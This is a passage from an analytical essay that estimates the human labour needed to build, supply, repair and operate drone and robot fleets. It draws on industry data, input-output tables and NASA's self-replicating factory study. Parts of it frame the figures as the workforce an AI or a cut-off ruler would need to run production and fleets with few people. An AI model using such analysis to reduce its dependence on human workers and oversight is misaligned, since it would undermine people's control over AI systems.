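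Few design changes affect every station, though. A new radio may not affect the motors or frame, and a software change may need no new tooling. A factory can automate the steps that stay the same and keep people where the changes happen. Motors are a good candidate because many versions of a drone can share one type. Motorskay, a Russian company, says its robotic line can stamp, wind and assemble up to 10,000 brushless motors a month, according to the Russian site Sdelano u nas, which would be enough for 2,500 quadcopters. The line took four months to design and start up. That was fast, but a drone version that lasts only four to eight weeks would be obsolete before a line built for it was ready.

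Makers can also reorganise the handwork. Vyriy, the Ukrainian company that trains assemblers in weeks, has moved to "one-piece flow". It has split assembly into small steps of similar length, and workers pass each drone straight to the next person instead of letting drones pile up between stations. Ivan Demydenko, deputy head of the department that introduced the method, told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal that in an ordinary workshop a product may get two minutes of work and then wait two hours. He says the new method lets a company make several times as many drones with the same money, because the money isn't tied up in half-built ones. New workers also learn faster, since each has only one small step to master.

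The company does not claim that each drone takes fewer hours of work, so the method may mainly save capital and training time. But it suits frequent design changes, because a new design may alter only a few steps, and only the people who do those steps need retraining. It also makes later automation easier, because an engineer can compare the steps and assign machines those that are simple and seldom change.

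### If retooling became cheap

The case against automation depends on the cost of retooling, which could fall. A reprogrammable robot can switch to a new task when its software changes, whereas fixed automation (machinery set up for one design) may need rebuilding. AI systems could write the new programs and design the grippers and jigs (frames that hold parts in place).

UBTech's plant is some evidence for this. The company made a digital copy of the workshop with Siemens, the German engineering group, and tests changes there before making them on the floor. Gasgoo reports that this reduces the cost of debugging on site. The line can also build several Walker and Cruzr models together. But switching between models that engineers have prepared for is easier than making an unforeseen change, such as the ones Ukrainian troops ask for. UBTech has published no figures on how long it takes to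 add a new model.

Programming is only part of the cost of automating. Suppose that in the example above, $60,000 of the $100,000 pays for programming and debugging, and the rest pays for new grippers, jigs, spoiled units and lost production. If AI did the programming for free, the break-even point would fall from about 8,300 drones to 3,300. That would help many manufacturers, but the one that builds 500 drones per version would still do better with human workers unless the total cost fell below $6,000. Factories could reduce the other costs by printing jigs overnight, or by designing drones so that new parts fit the old gripper. A robot with hands as capable as a person's would need very little new tooling, and by the same rule, machines would then be cheaper than people almost everywhere.

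Automation can also save fewer hours of work than planned, as Tesla found in 2018. The company planned to build hundreds of thousands of Model 3 cars, more than enough to justify a highly automated line, but the machinery didn't work well enough. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts meant to feed parts to the line. It also gave up on a robot that laid fibreglass mats on battery packs, because it kept failing to pick up the soft material. Tests then showed that the car didn't need the mats. That April, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake".

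Robots see and grip better than they did in 2018, so the same attempt might go better today. But a machine that jams every hour needs someone nearby, which reduces the labour it saves. A manufacturer that automates a step before it has worked out the product's design may also spend a lot of money on a step it could have removed.

Frontline plans to build its drones in Germany through a joint project with Quantum Systems, a German drone maker. It plans to automate only the processes where automation would not make the drones harder to change.

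## Who makes the parts and materials?

A drone factory with no assemblers would still need people to make the parts. A small camera drone that sells for $500 might have four motors, a battery, a few circuit boards, a camera and a light frame. Suppliers put about 10 hours of work into every $1,000 of American durable goods, according to the figures in the first section, so this drone would take them roughly five hours, on top of the three hours of assembly. The true number is probably higher, because many small-drone parts come from China, where a dollar buys more labour. An executive at ePropelled, an American motor maker, says in Business NH Magazine's *Propelling Drone Production in Laconia* that China has historically handled 90% of drone production and propulsion systems, though his company competes with Chinese suppliers.

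### Motors and the Tobyhanna line

In mid-2026 the US Army opened its own production line for one of these parts, small brushless motors, at Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania. The Army's *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives* presents the line as a step towards ending reliance on foreign suppliers. Colonel James Crocker, who helps run the modernisation of the Army's depots and arsenals, told Aerospace America that the line will make up to 500,000 motors a year with 5 to 15 operators.

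At 1,736 hours a year per operator, that comes to one to three minutes of operator time per motor, or 4 to 12 minutes for the four motors on a quadcopter. This may be too low. Breaking Defense gives the line's top speed as 1,500 motors a day, so making 500,000 in a year would take 333 days at full speed. If Crocker counted only one shift's crew, covering that many days would take about 50% more people. The Army's first goal is smaller, at 200,000 motors.

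Operators are also a small part of a motor company's staff. The Laconia Daily Sun reports that ePropelled plans to employ more than 350 people at its plant in Laconia, New Hampshire, and make hundreds of thousands of motors and controllers there a year. If that means 300,000, each product takes about two hours of work. This is only a rough comparison, because the 350 presumably include engineers and salespeople, and the company also makes motors for boats and ground vehicles. But two hours is so much more than three minutes that counting only operators must leave out most of the labour.

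Tobyhanna Army Depot also plans to buy a large part of each motor. The fixed half of a brushless motor has a core of thin steel sheets with copper wire wound around it. The depot has asked companies whether they could supply up to 40,000 of these cores a month, or 480,000 a year, nearly one for every motor the line can make. Workers outside the depot will roll the steel and stamp the sheets, and their hours still count in *u*, the upstream labour.

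The depot's new circuit-board line has even fewer operators. Crocker says one or two people can run it and make 90,000 to 150,000 boards a year, or about one or two minutes per board. The Army wants to reach around a million, according to Defense Daily. Someone else still has to make the chips for the boards.

Tobyhanna is even trying to automate wiring harnesses, which the last section found were among the hardest parts for robots to handle. Weber (2026), in *U.S. Army Invests in New Assembly Technology to Boost Drone Production*, reported that the depot was to receive three robotic systems for this work by September. Two other Army sites are to make drone structures and assemble batteries. The Army first planned to build whole drones under its SkyFoundry programme. Crocker says the effort now focuses on components, and that the Army didn't want production lines that would stop being useful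 when "the next thing comes out". None of the lines he described makes chips or magnets.

### Magnets, batteries and metal parts

The magnets in drone motors are usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A magnet maker melts the alloy, grinds it to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field, bakes it and cuts it to shape. Machines do most of this work. Assuming a drone's four motors contain a total of 20 grams of magnet, Ukraine's 7 million drones a year would need 140 tonnes, a small fraction of one large magnet plant's output.

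Refining the neodymium for magnets is an earlier and harder step. Ores contain neodymium mixed with other rare-earth elements that react almost identically, so a refinery has to pass them through a long series of solvent tanks to separate them. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that China does 85–90% of the world's rare-earth processing and that a new processing plant takes 7 to 10 years to build. A builder cut off from China would need such a plant, with its chemists and maintenance crews, to make even a few tonnes of magnets.

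Factories make battery cells on long automated lines. Machines coat metal foil with a paste, dry and press it, wind or stack the layers, and fill the cell with electrolyte in very dry air. People load the rolls of foil and deal with faults. Joining finished cells into a drone's battery pack is closer to the manual work of final assembly, and the Army's battery line may do only this step.

Machining began to need far fewer operators decades ago. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a system at Ingersoll-Rand, an American machinery maker, in which six computer-controlled tools could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each 12-hour shift. The same output would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators. Japan's trade and industry ministry had also sponsored a study of a plant that was forecast to need a crew of ten instead of about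 750 workers.

### Chips

Most companies that design chips don't own a chip factory, and many hire TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. TSMC says it and its subsidiaries can process the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch silicon wafers a year. A wafer that size yields roughly 6,000 working chips of 10 square millimetres each. If a drone used ten such chips, Ukraine's 7 million drones would take fewer than 12,000 wafers, or about six hours of TSMC's capacity.

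In a modern chip plant, automatic carriers move the wafers between machines. Many of the staff are engineers and technicians who keep the machines working and find out why chips fail. TSMC employs tens of thousands of people. If it employed 100,000, which is probably a little high, each wafer would take about ten hours of work and each small chip about six seconds, so the drone's ten chips would take about a minute of labour at TSMC.

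Chipmaking also depends on many people outside the chip plants. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. ASML employs tens of thousands of people and, according to dnhkng, has more than 5,000 suppliers. The plants also use a lot of power. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in June 2026 that the company consumes nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan.

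Power stations need few people for the amount of electricity they produce. Fossil-fuel power generation employed 83,100 people in the United States in 2019, according to *The Employment Impact of Curtailing Fossil Fuel Use* from CEPR, a Washington think tank. Fossil-fuel plants supplied more than half of the country's electricity that year. The employment figure excludes coal miners, gas drillers and the crews who repair power lines.

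### Counting the jobs behind a purchase

Operators' minutes for the motors, boards and chips add up to less than half an hour per drone, far below the five hours that the durable-goods average implies. Some of the difference arises because the sum omits parts such as the battery and the frame. Much of the rest is the work of engineers, lorry drivers, cleaners, the people who build and repair the machines, and the suppliers' own suppliers. The input-output tables from the first section can include all of them.

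Suppose an economy has three industries. Drone makers spend 60 cents of every dollar of sales on parts. Parts makers spend 20 cents on other parts and 25 cents on materials, and materials producers spend 20 cents on parts for their machines. If a customer orders $1 million of drones, the drone makers buy $600,000 of parts. To make those, the parts makers buy $120,000 of other parts and $150,000 of materials. This leads to further rounds of purchases, each smaller than the last. All the rounds together add up to $800,000 of parts and $200,000 of materials.

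Suppose each million dollars of output takes 2 jobs in drone making, 4 in parts and 1.5 in materials. The order then supports 2 jobs in drone making, 3.2 in parts and 0.3 in materials. Automating drone assembly completely would remove at most 2 of these 5.5 jobs.

With hundreds of industries, statisticians solve all the rounds at once:

x = d + Ax, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d is what final customers buy from each industry, A is what each industry buys from every other per dollar of its own output, I is the identity matrix, and x is what each industry must produce. Multiplying x by each industry's jobs per dollar of output gives the employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tables came in two sets, the first giving the output that a purchase requires and the second giving the jobs.

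The figures in the table below come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries*. The last row gives the institute's durable-goods average from the first section.

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.72 | 2.72 | 21% |
| Coal mining | 1.27 | 4.19 | 23% |
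| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 3.73 | 24% |
| Durable manufacturing | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |

Some large mines already use driverless haul trucks. But even if a metal mine had no workers at all, more than three quarters of the jobs needed to produce its ore would remain, and building and servicing the trucks would add more. Similarly, aerospace has 180 supplier jobs for every 100 direct ones, so an aircraft factory with no workers would remove only 36% of the jobs needed to build its aircraft.

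The institute also counts "induced" jobs, which exist because workers spend their wages on food, housing and other things. Metal ore mining has 1.81 of them per million dollars. A company that buys ore can ignore these jobs, but a cut-off builder has to feed and house its workers. Replacing a miner with a machine therefore also saves some of the work done by farmers and construction workers. A harsh ruler could get by with fewer induced jobs than the table implies, because the table reflects what Americans choose to buy.

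By these ratios, a drone requires very little mining labour. If it contained $5 worth of metal ore, probably an overestimate, the ore would take about three minutes of work at the mine and its suppliers. For 7 million drones, that is about 170 jobs, including about 40 at the mine. But a drone needs copper, lithium, neodymium and several other metals, and 40 people could not run a separate mine for each. Using input-output tables means assuming that an industry making half as much needs half as many workers, and this assumption fails when output is very small.

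### When a chip plant makes very little

A chip plant needs nearly its full staff whether it makes chips for a few thousand drones or several million. Staff have to keep the air clean, purify the water, maintain every type of machine and watch for faults, and much of what they know is hard to write down. TSMC can spread that labour over 534 customers, but a builder cut off from the market would need nearly a full staff just to supply itself.

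dnhkng writes that a chip plant breaks even at around 70% of its capacity and becomes unsustainable below 50–60%. Those thresholds are about money, so a government or an AI that didn't care about profit could run a plant at 1%. It would still have to staff the plant, and also the factories that make its chemicals and spare parts. dnhkng's example is the light-sensitive coating used to print chips, whose makers also serve car, medical and consumer electronics companies. If those customers disappeared, the makers might close the product line instead of shrinking it.

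To include this in the headcount formula, split the upstream labour into two parts. Let v be the hours that rise with each extra drone, and F the hours that the supply chain takes each year however little it makes. Then

u = v + F / P

F makes up nearly all of the workforce when P, the number of drones built in a year, is small, and very little of it when P is large. Suppose, ignoring v for simplicity, that the smallest complete supply chain, from mines to chips, needs 50,000 people (an invented number).

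| Drones a year | Assemblers, at 3 hours per drone | Share of all workers whom automatic assembly would replace |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 1,700 | 3% |
| 7 million | 12,000 | 19% |

A cut-off builder who wants a small fleet therefore gains almost nothing by automating assembly. A builder on Ukraine's scale saves substantially, though including v would reduce the saving. The 50,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because nobody has had a reason to build the smallest possible chip industry. University laboratories make simple chips with small teams, but they buy their wafers, chemicals and machines from the ordinary chip industry.

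The strongest argument against a large F is that simple drones don't need new chips. A motor controller or a basic flight computer can use decades-old designs. TSMC still develops versions of its 0.13- and 0.18-micron processes, which were advanced around 2000, for power chips and similar products. A plant can make such chips without ASML's most complex machines, but it still needs clean rooms, pure chemicals and skilled staff.

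Stockpiles are even better, because chips are light. If the ten chips in a drone weighed 10 grams together, the chips for a million drones would weigh 10 tonnes, about one lorry load. A ruler who expected sanctions could buy many years' supply in advance, provided later drones used the same chips.

Salvage could replace some of the rest. A discarded phone contains a camera, a processor, motion sensors, a satellite-navigation receiver and radios, which is most of what a drone needs. If removing, testing and adapting the parts took an hour and a half per drone, salvaging enough for 100,000 drones a year would take about 86 workers, who would be far easier to find than the staff of a chip plant. But the parts would come in hundreds of different types, and robots work best with identical parts, so a builder who relied on salvage might need more people on the assembly line.

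None of this removes F for a system that has to last indefinitely, because stocks run out and AI systems need replacement chips far more advanced than those in a drone.

### Closure and the lunar factory

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make. NASA examined it in 1980, during a ten-week study of automation in space. Four of the participants designed a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. In the study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the factory starts as a 100-ton "seed" of robots, chemical plant, machine tools, computers and solar cells. Each year it turns lunar soil into another 100 tons of the same equipment.

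The team considered full closure possible in principle but expected only partial closure in the near term. Earlier studies had found that space factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The last few per cent are so hard partly because of the machines that make the parts. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a bearing machine. That machine has parts of its own, some of which the factory may not be able to make either, so it needs more machines. The team's condition for this process to end was that each part must require, on average, fewer than one new part. If the factory starts with n kinds of part and each requires k new ones, the total is

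n + nk + nk² + … = n / (1 − k)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if k is 0.5 and 20,000 if k is 0.95. If k is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit. In the economy as a whole, a finite set of machines can make all the others, but people run that economy. Freitas and Gilbreath's report says the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

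A factory that copies itself must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough to finish the copy on schedule. It also needs enough energy and enough information to control the work. If people on Earth supervise the factory by radio, it lacks closure in information even if it makes all its own parts.

Rare materials are the other obstacle, and the team put numbers on it. For each chemical element, they calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

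R = O / (E × I)

R is the number of kilograms of soil a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of machinery. It equals O / (E × I), where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, assumed to be 93%. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine is 50% iron and 1% copper. The soil is 13.2% iron, so R for iron is about 4. It contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so R for copper is about 750. A factory that processed 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine would get the iron it needed but almost none of the copper.

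The team made the same calculation for three full lists of elements. In each case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output gave more than 90% closure. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for their own factory design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. They concluded that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper, and that a factory that had to be fully independent should use few elements, mostly common ones.

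Raw materials would be a much smaller problem on Earth. Mined copper ore is often around 0.6% copper, and at that grade the same machine would need less than 2 kilograms of ore for its copper. Scrap is even richer in copper. But ball bearings and chips would still be a problem.

These percentages also measure mass, which is a poor guide to labour. Chips might be 2% of a drone's weight, so a builder could make 98% of the drone by mass and still depend on the entire chip industry. Vitamin parts are light enough to import, stockpile or smuggle. But for a builder who can do none of these, making the vitamin parts may take most of the labour in the system.

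Later work has not found an easy way around the last few per cent. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar factories, calls nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. The factory must make all its components and all the tools needed to make them.

Engineers have had little chance to test whether machines can make all their own parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the NASA team's proposal to work up to this ability, called closure, in three stages. In the first, robot arms would assemble another set of arms and a computer from large ready-made pieces, such as joints and finished circuit cards. In the second, they would start from single chips, motors, bearings and gears. They would not build the machines that make such parts until the third. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the agency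 never funded the plan. UBTech's plant in Liuzhou, where robots and people assemble humanoid robots, partly resembles the first stage.

The NASA team also doubted that a factory with nobody in it would be the best design, because it might prove inefficient or uneconomical unless a few people lived on site to deal with unforeseen problems. Freitas and Zachary considered a factory whose human inhabitants help it to copy itself. Such a factory could make all its own parts, but would stop growing and eventually stop working if the people left.

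## How many people does it take to keep a fleet running?

A finished drone or robot still needs people to repair and operate it, which is the N × (m + r) part of the headcount formula. Repair is easier to estimate than operation, because it depends mainly on how often the machines break and how long they take to fix.

### Breakdowns

The basic sum is

repair hours = working hours / hours between failures × hours per repair

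Suppose 10,000 robots each work 5,000 hours a year, fail every 500 hours and take four hours to fix. Together they work 50 million hours and fail 100,000 times a year, so they need 400,000 hours of repair. That would take 200 technicians working 2,000 hours a year, each looking after 50 robots, or 230 technicians working the 1,736 hours that the US Army assumes.

If the robots failed every 100 hours, or about once a week at this pace, the same fleet would need 1,000 technicians. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. He thinks it would not be economically viable, but grants that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing the robots. Repairing a thousand robots a week would take about 100 technicians, at four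 hours per repair.

The sum leaves out routine servicing and travel. If a technician drives an hour each way to reach a broken robot, a four-hour repair takes six hours.

Starship's sidewalk robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunches at four miles an hour, may show how much this matters. Lee saw them at George Mason University in Virginia six years before the interview, and wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He guesses that the robots were held back by the engineering work of making them reliable and easy to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and low profit margins.

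A made-up example shows how these causes could combine. Suppose each delivery robot earns $4,000 a year before repairs and a technician costs $60,000. If one technician can maintain 50 robots, repairs cost $1,200 per robot and the company makes $2,800 on each. If a technician can maintain only ten, repairs cost $6,000 and the company loses $2,000 per robot, even though the robots deliver lunches well. A humanoid has many more joints that can wear out, and making them last is a separate engineering problem.

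### Robots that repair each other

A fleet could do without technicians if its robots repaired each other. This works only if a repair, including making any spare parts, takes fewer robot-hours than a robot works between failures. Dividing the repair hours by the working hours between failures gives the share of the fleet's work that goes into keeping it running.

| Hours between failures | Robot-hours per repair, parts included | Share of work spent on repair |
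|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 68 | 14% |
| 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 50 | 68 | 136% |

The top row assumes that robots take twice as long as people to make a repair and that parts require no labour. In the other rows, the parts take another 60 hours of labour. The fleet in the last row cannot keep up with its repairs, so fewer and fewer of its robots would work. The fleet in the third row can keep running, but its robots have to work about three hours for every hour of useful output, because repairing each other also wears them out.

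Spare parts are the difficult part of this condition, especially for a small fleet. Suppose again, using the last section's invented figure, that the smallest complete supply chain takes the work of 50,000 people however little it makes. That is about 87 million hours a year. A fleet of 10,000 robots works only 50 million hours, so it could not supply its own parts even if the robots were as fast as people and did nothing else. A million robots of the same speed, each working the same hours, would spend less than 2% of their time supplying parts. Self-maintenance therefore gets easier as the fleet grows, at least until the fleet runs short of something other than labour.

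An average can also hide the failures that robots can't repair at all. Each robot in the example fails ten times a year. If robots could fix 99% of these failures, each would still have about a one-in-ten chance every year of breaking down for good. Without new robots, half the fleet would be gone in about seven years. About 12 human specialists could prevent this by repairing the 1,000 failures a year that robots couldn't fix, at 20 hours each. So robots that could do almost all of the repairs would reduce the number of technicians from 230 to around a dozen, but replacing the last dozen might be much harder.

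### The people behind a Reaper

The labour needed to operate a fleet varies far more than the labour needed to repair it. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that the US Air Force uses for surveillance and strikes, is at the high end. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator who controls the cameras. One crew near the area of operations handles take-off and landing, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission.

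The Air Force measures its drone operations in "combat lines". One line, or patrol, keeps a drone over a region almost continuously and includes the flights there and back. Staffing two seats around the clock takes about ten people, but a whole patrol takes about 170, according to *Apples and Oranges*, an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine item from when the Air Force still flew the Predator, which preceded the Reaper. If each person worked 1,736 hours a year, that would be about 34 hours of work for every hour of patrol. At that rate, the 60 lines that the Air Force flew in 2015 would have needed more than 10,000 people.

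Most of these people don't fly the aircraft. In the Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, Clausen counts more than 30 career fields behind each patrol, including maintenance, intelligence and weather forecasting. Clausen also lists an intelligence coordinator as a third member of the team that flies the mission.

Even the crews are much larger than filling the seats requires. In September 2019, the Air Force had 1,320 active-duty pilots and 919 sensor operators for these drones. If it was still flying 60 lines, that was about 37 people per line, nearly four times the ten needed to fill two seats. Some of them were teaching, training or handling take-offs and landings. The Air Force still considered itself short of people, because it had authorised 1,652 pilots and 1,277 sensor operators. Its units had been in continuous combat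 since 2007, and it wanted to give them time away from operations to train and take leave.

Software that did all the flying and pointed the cameras might therefore save 37 of the 170 people, though the two figures come from different years. The mechanics and intelligence staff would still be needed. The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, takes about 260 people per patrol, of whom some 160 are imagery analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force spokesman warned against comparing the two totals directly, since the Global Hawk collects far more information. For a drone like this, as for fixed cameras with human watchers, software that interprets images could save more labour than an autopilot.

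### Drones that fly once

FPV drones hardly need mechanics, because most of them fly only once, but flying them takes a crew. The pilot wears video goggles and can't do anything else during the flight, so one to three other people usually prepare the drones, follow the map and look after the radio link. The drone may be in the air for less than half an hour, but the crew also has to travel to its position, wait and get back.

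Operating a drone fleet can take more people than building it. Suppose Ukraine used all 7 million of the drones it expects to make in 2026, or about 19,000 a day. If each three-person crew flew five a day, Ukraine would need about 3,800 crews in position, or 11,500 people. If crews spent half their time resting, training and travelling, the total would be about 23,000, nearly twice the 12,000 people who could assemble the drones. The crew size, the five flights a day and the time away are assumptions. At two flights a day, the total would be nearly 58,000.

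These crews have replaced some infantry. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reported that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, sensors and mines doing much of the defending. Holding that stretch also takes drone crews, their suppliers and the gunners behind them. Ukraine's lines are this thin because it is short of soldiers, not because it chose them for efficiency. Its front-line units often have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have.

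The crews also do work that belongs in the factory. Lika Volovich, a former drone crew commander, complained in a November 2026 column for the Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine that she and her colleagues had to reinstall software, rebuild drones and swap components. Sometimes the battlefield had changed faster than the manufacturers could react. At other times the drones were not good enough, but the unit would get no others. She considers it normal for a crew to update a drone's software, but not to resolder its parts or work out how to make it fly properly.

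Volovich now works for NOCTIS, a company that makes interceptor drones, so she has an interest in presenting good support as a reason to choose a manufacturer. She also says that crews did much of this work when she served, especially when FPV drones were new, so it is unclear how common it still is. Half an hour of rework on each of 7 million drones would take the equivalent of about 2,000 full-time workers. A count of factory staff would not include this work, so a factory could appear to save labour by leaving more of it to soldiers.

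Work moved back to the manufacturer still has to be done. NOCTIS sets up a group chat for each crew, sends instructions and videos, offers training, and studies recordings of failed flights with its developers. Volovich wants veterans for these jobs because they understand that a crew with a target in view can't wait five hours for a reply.

### Waymo's 3,000 cars

Robotaxis need far less labour to operate. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that these specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts and can only give the truck information or advice (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). None of the seven would say how often people step in (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

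Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Half of the assistants are in the Philippines. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to the pool of assistants, and whoever is free answers. Waymo's letter to Markey describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and in most cases the car resolves the problem before anyone answers.

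The ratio of 43 cars per assistant understates the staff needed for two reasons. First, it counts every car, including those that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be driving at any moment, or 23 per assistant on duty. Second, it counts only the assistants on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 350 employees, so the fleet has fewer than nine cars per employee.

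Even so, driving these cars by hand would take more than 20 times as many people as assisting them remotely, or about 8,000 drivers at the same assumed speed. In the headcount formula, r falls from about 4,600 hours of driving per car per year to about 200 hours of remote assistance.

But remote assistants are only a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter refers to "thousands of jobs" supporting its service, including mechanics, cleaners, security guards, electricians, test drivers and the people who build its depots. If this means 2,000, there is one worker for every one and a half cars, not counting the remote assistants. Waymo had a reason to make the number sound large, since it was writing to a senator worried about jobs going overseas. Some of the work, such as building depots, is also temporary. Still, short daily tasks take a lot of people. Spending ten minutes a day cleaning and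 plugging in each car would occupy about 105 workers.

Somebody also has to go to a stuck car. Waymo has a US-based team that deals with the police after a collision and arranges towing, but the tow-truck driver may work for another company. As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Tesla's letter, this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency crew or a Tesla employee. If each of 3,000 cars needed one two-hour visit a month, the visits would take about 40 people.

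### How many machines can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple measure called fan-out. It compares how long a robot can work usefully while its operator ignores it with how much attention it then needs:

fan-out = time left alone / attention needed + 1

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten of them, a fan-out of ten. While the person helps one robot, the other nine work alone. An ordinary car or an FPV drone needs its operator's constant attention, so its fan-out is one. At the other extreme, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gives the example of a factory robot that runs for days or months after a day of setup.

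Simply slowing the robots down can increase the number that one person can run under this formula, without any more work getting done. Olsen and Goodrich note that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer, because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle.

It also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that had to find targets among obstacles. They first measured how long a robot could run on its own before it got stuck, but operators consistently stepped in sooner. They saw a robot heading into a dead end and turned it round early, or didn't trust it to get past small problems. The attention each robot needs also rises with the number of robots. Giving a command is a minor part of the job, because the operator first has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing and work out what went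 wrong.

Robots also lose time waiting for their operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) lists three kinds of waiting: while the operator solves the robot's problem, is busy with other machines, or catches up with a new situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found, in a simulation of several drones, that including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Even with highly automated drones that called on the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. These reductions would cut the ten robots above to three or six.

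Robots would sometimes wait for help even in normal operation. The ten robots would fully occupy their operator only if each needed help just as the operator finished with the previous one. If requests came at random and help took a minute on average, queueing theory predicts that a robot would wait about two minutes for it, and about seven and a half robots would be working at any moment, instead of nine. A large pool of operators shortens these waits because someone is usually free, which is one advantage of Waymo's system over giving each assistant a fixed group of 43 cars.

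A pool of assistants doesn't help much when one cause affects all the machines. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights, and every car needs 30 seconds of advice at each junction, with two minutes of driving between junctions. The fan-out drops to five, so 70 assistants can handle 350 cars. If 1,000 cars are on the road, most of them will be stopped, waiting for advice.

Remote assistants can fall behind when many vehicles need help at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and Waymo cars blocked streets. Waymo said that its cars could cross dark junctions by themselves but sometimes asked for confirmation, and that so many asked at once that some answers came late. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told US Senator Ed Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service when necessary.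 An army can't take its drones out of service during an attack, and jamming could make every drone need help at the same moment and cut the operators off from all of them.

### Is the limit legal or technical?

The ratios that people report for different systems measure different things, so the table separates routine use from other cases.

| System | Machines per person at the controls | Kind of use |
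|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, crew of three | 0.3 | routine combat |
| Reaper | 0.5 | routine combat |
| Swarmer | 1 to 3 | combat, small groups |
| Swarmer | about 8 | test |
| Chinese robotaxis | 3 | former legal limit |
| Waymo | 43 | routine service, parked cars included |
| Drone light show | thousands | rehearsed display |

Swarmer is a Ukrainian company whose software lets a group of drones coordinate its own attack. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that troops usually used it with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight, and that the company had tested it with 25. Missions had a crew of three. That is fewer people than a separate crew for each drone would require, but it is far from one soldier commanding hundreds. One person can start thousands of drones in a light show because every drone follows a path fixed in advance, nobody interferes, and an operator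 who sees a problem can end the show.

China is the clearest case of a legal limit on how many machines one person can oversee. Its regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, according to a comment quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. They have since loosened the rule. American aviation rules have also long required a waiver for one pilot to fly more than one small commercial drone at a time, even when the drones can follow their routes unaided.

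Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that no federal standard governs remote assistance for American robotaxis, so the technology and Waymo's own caution mostly determine its ratio of assistants to cars. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and it expects to adjust its staffing accordingly. Assistants can also cause errors. After one gave a Waymo car wrong information, the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. For FPV drones, the limit is almost entirely technical, because someone has to steer. If software took over the steering, a government could still require a person to approve each strike, and that rule would then determine the ratio of people to drones.

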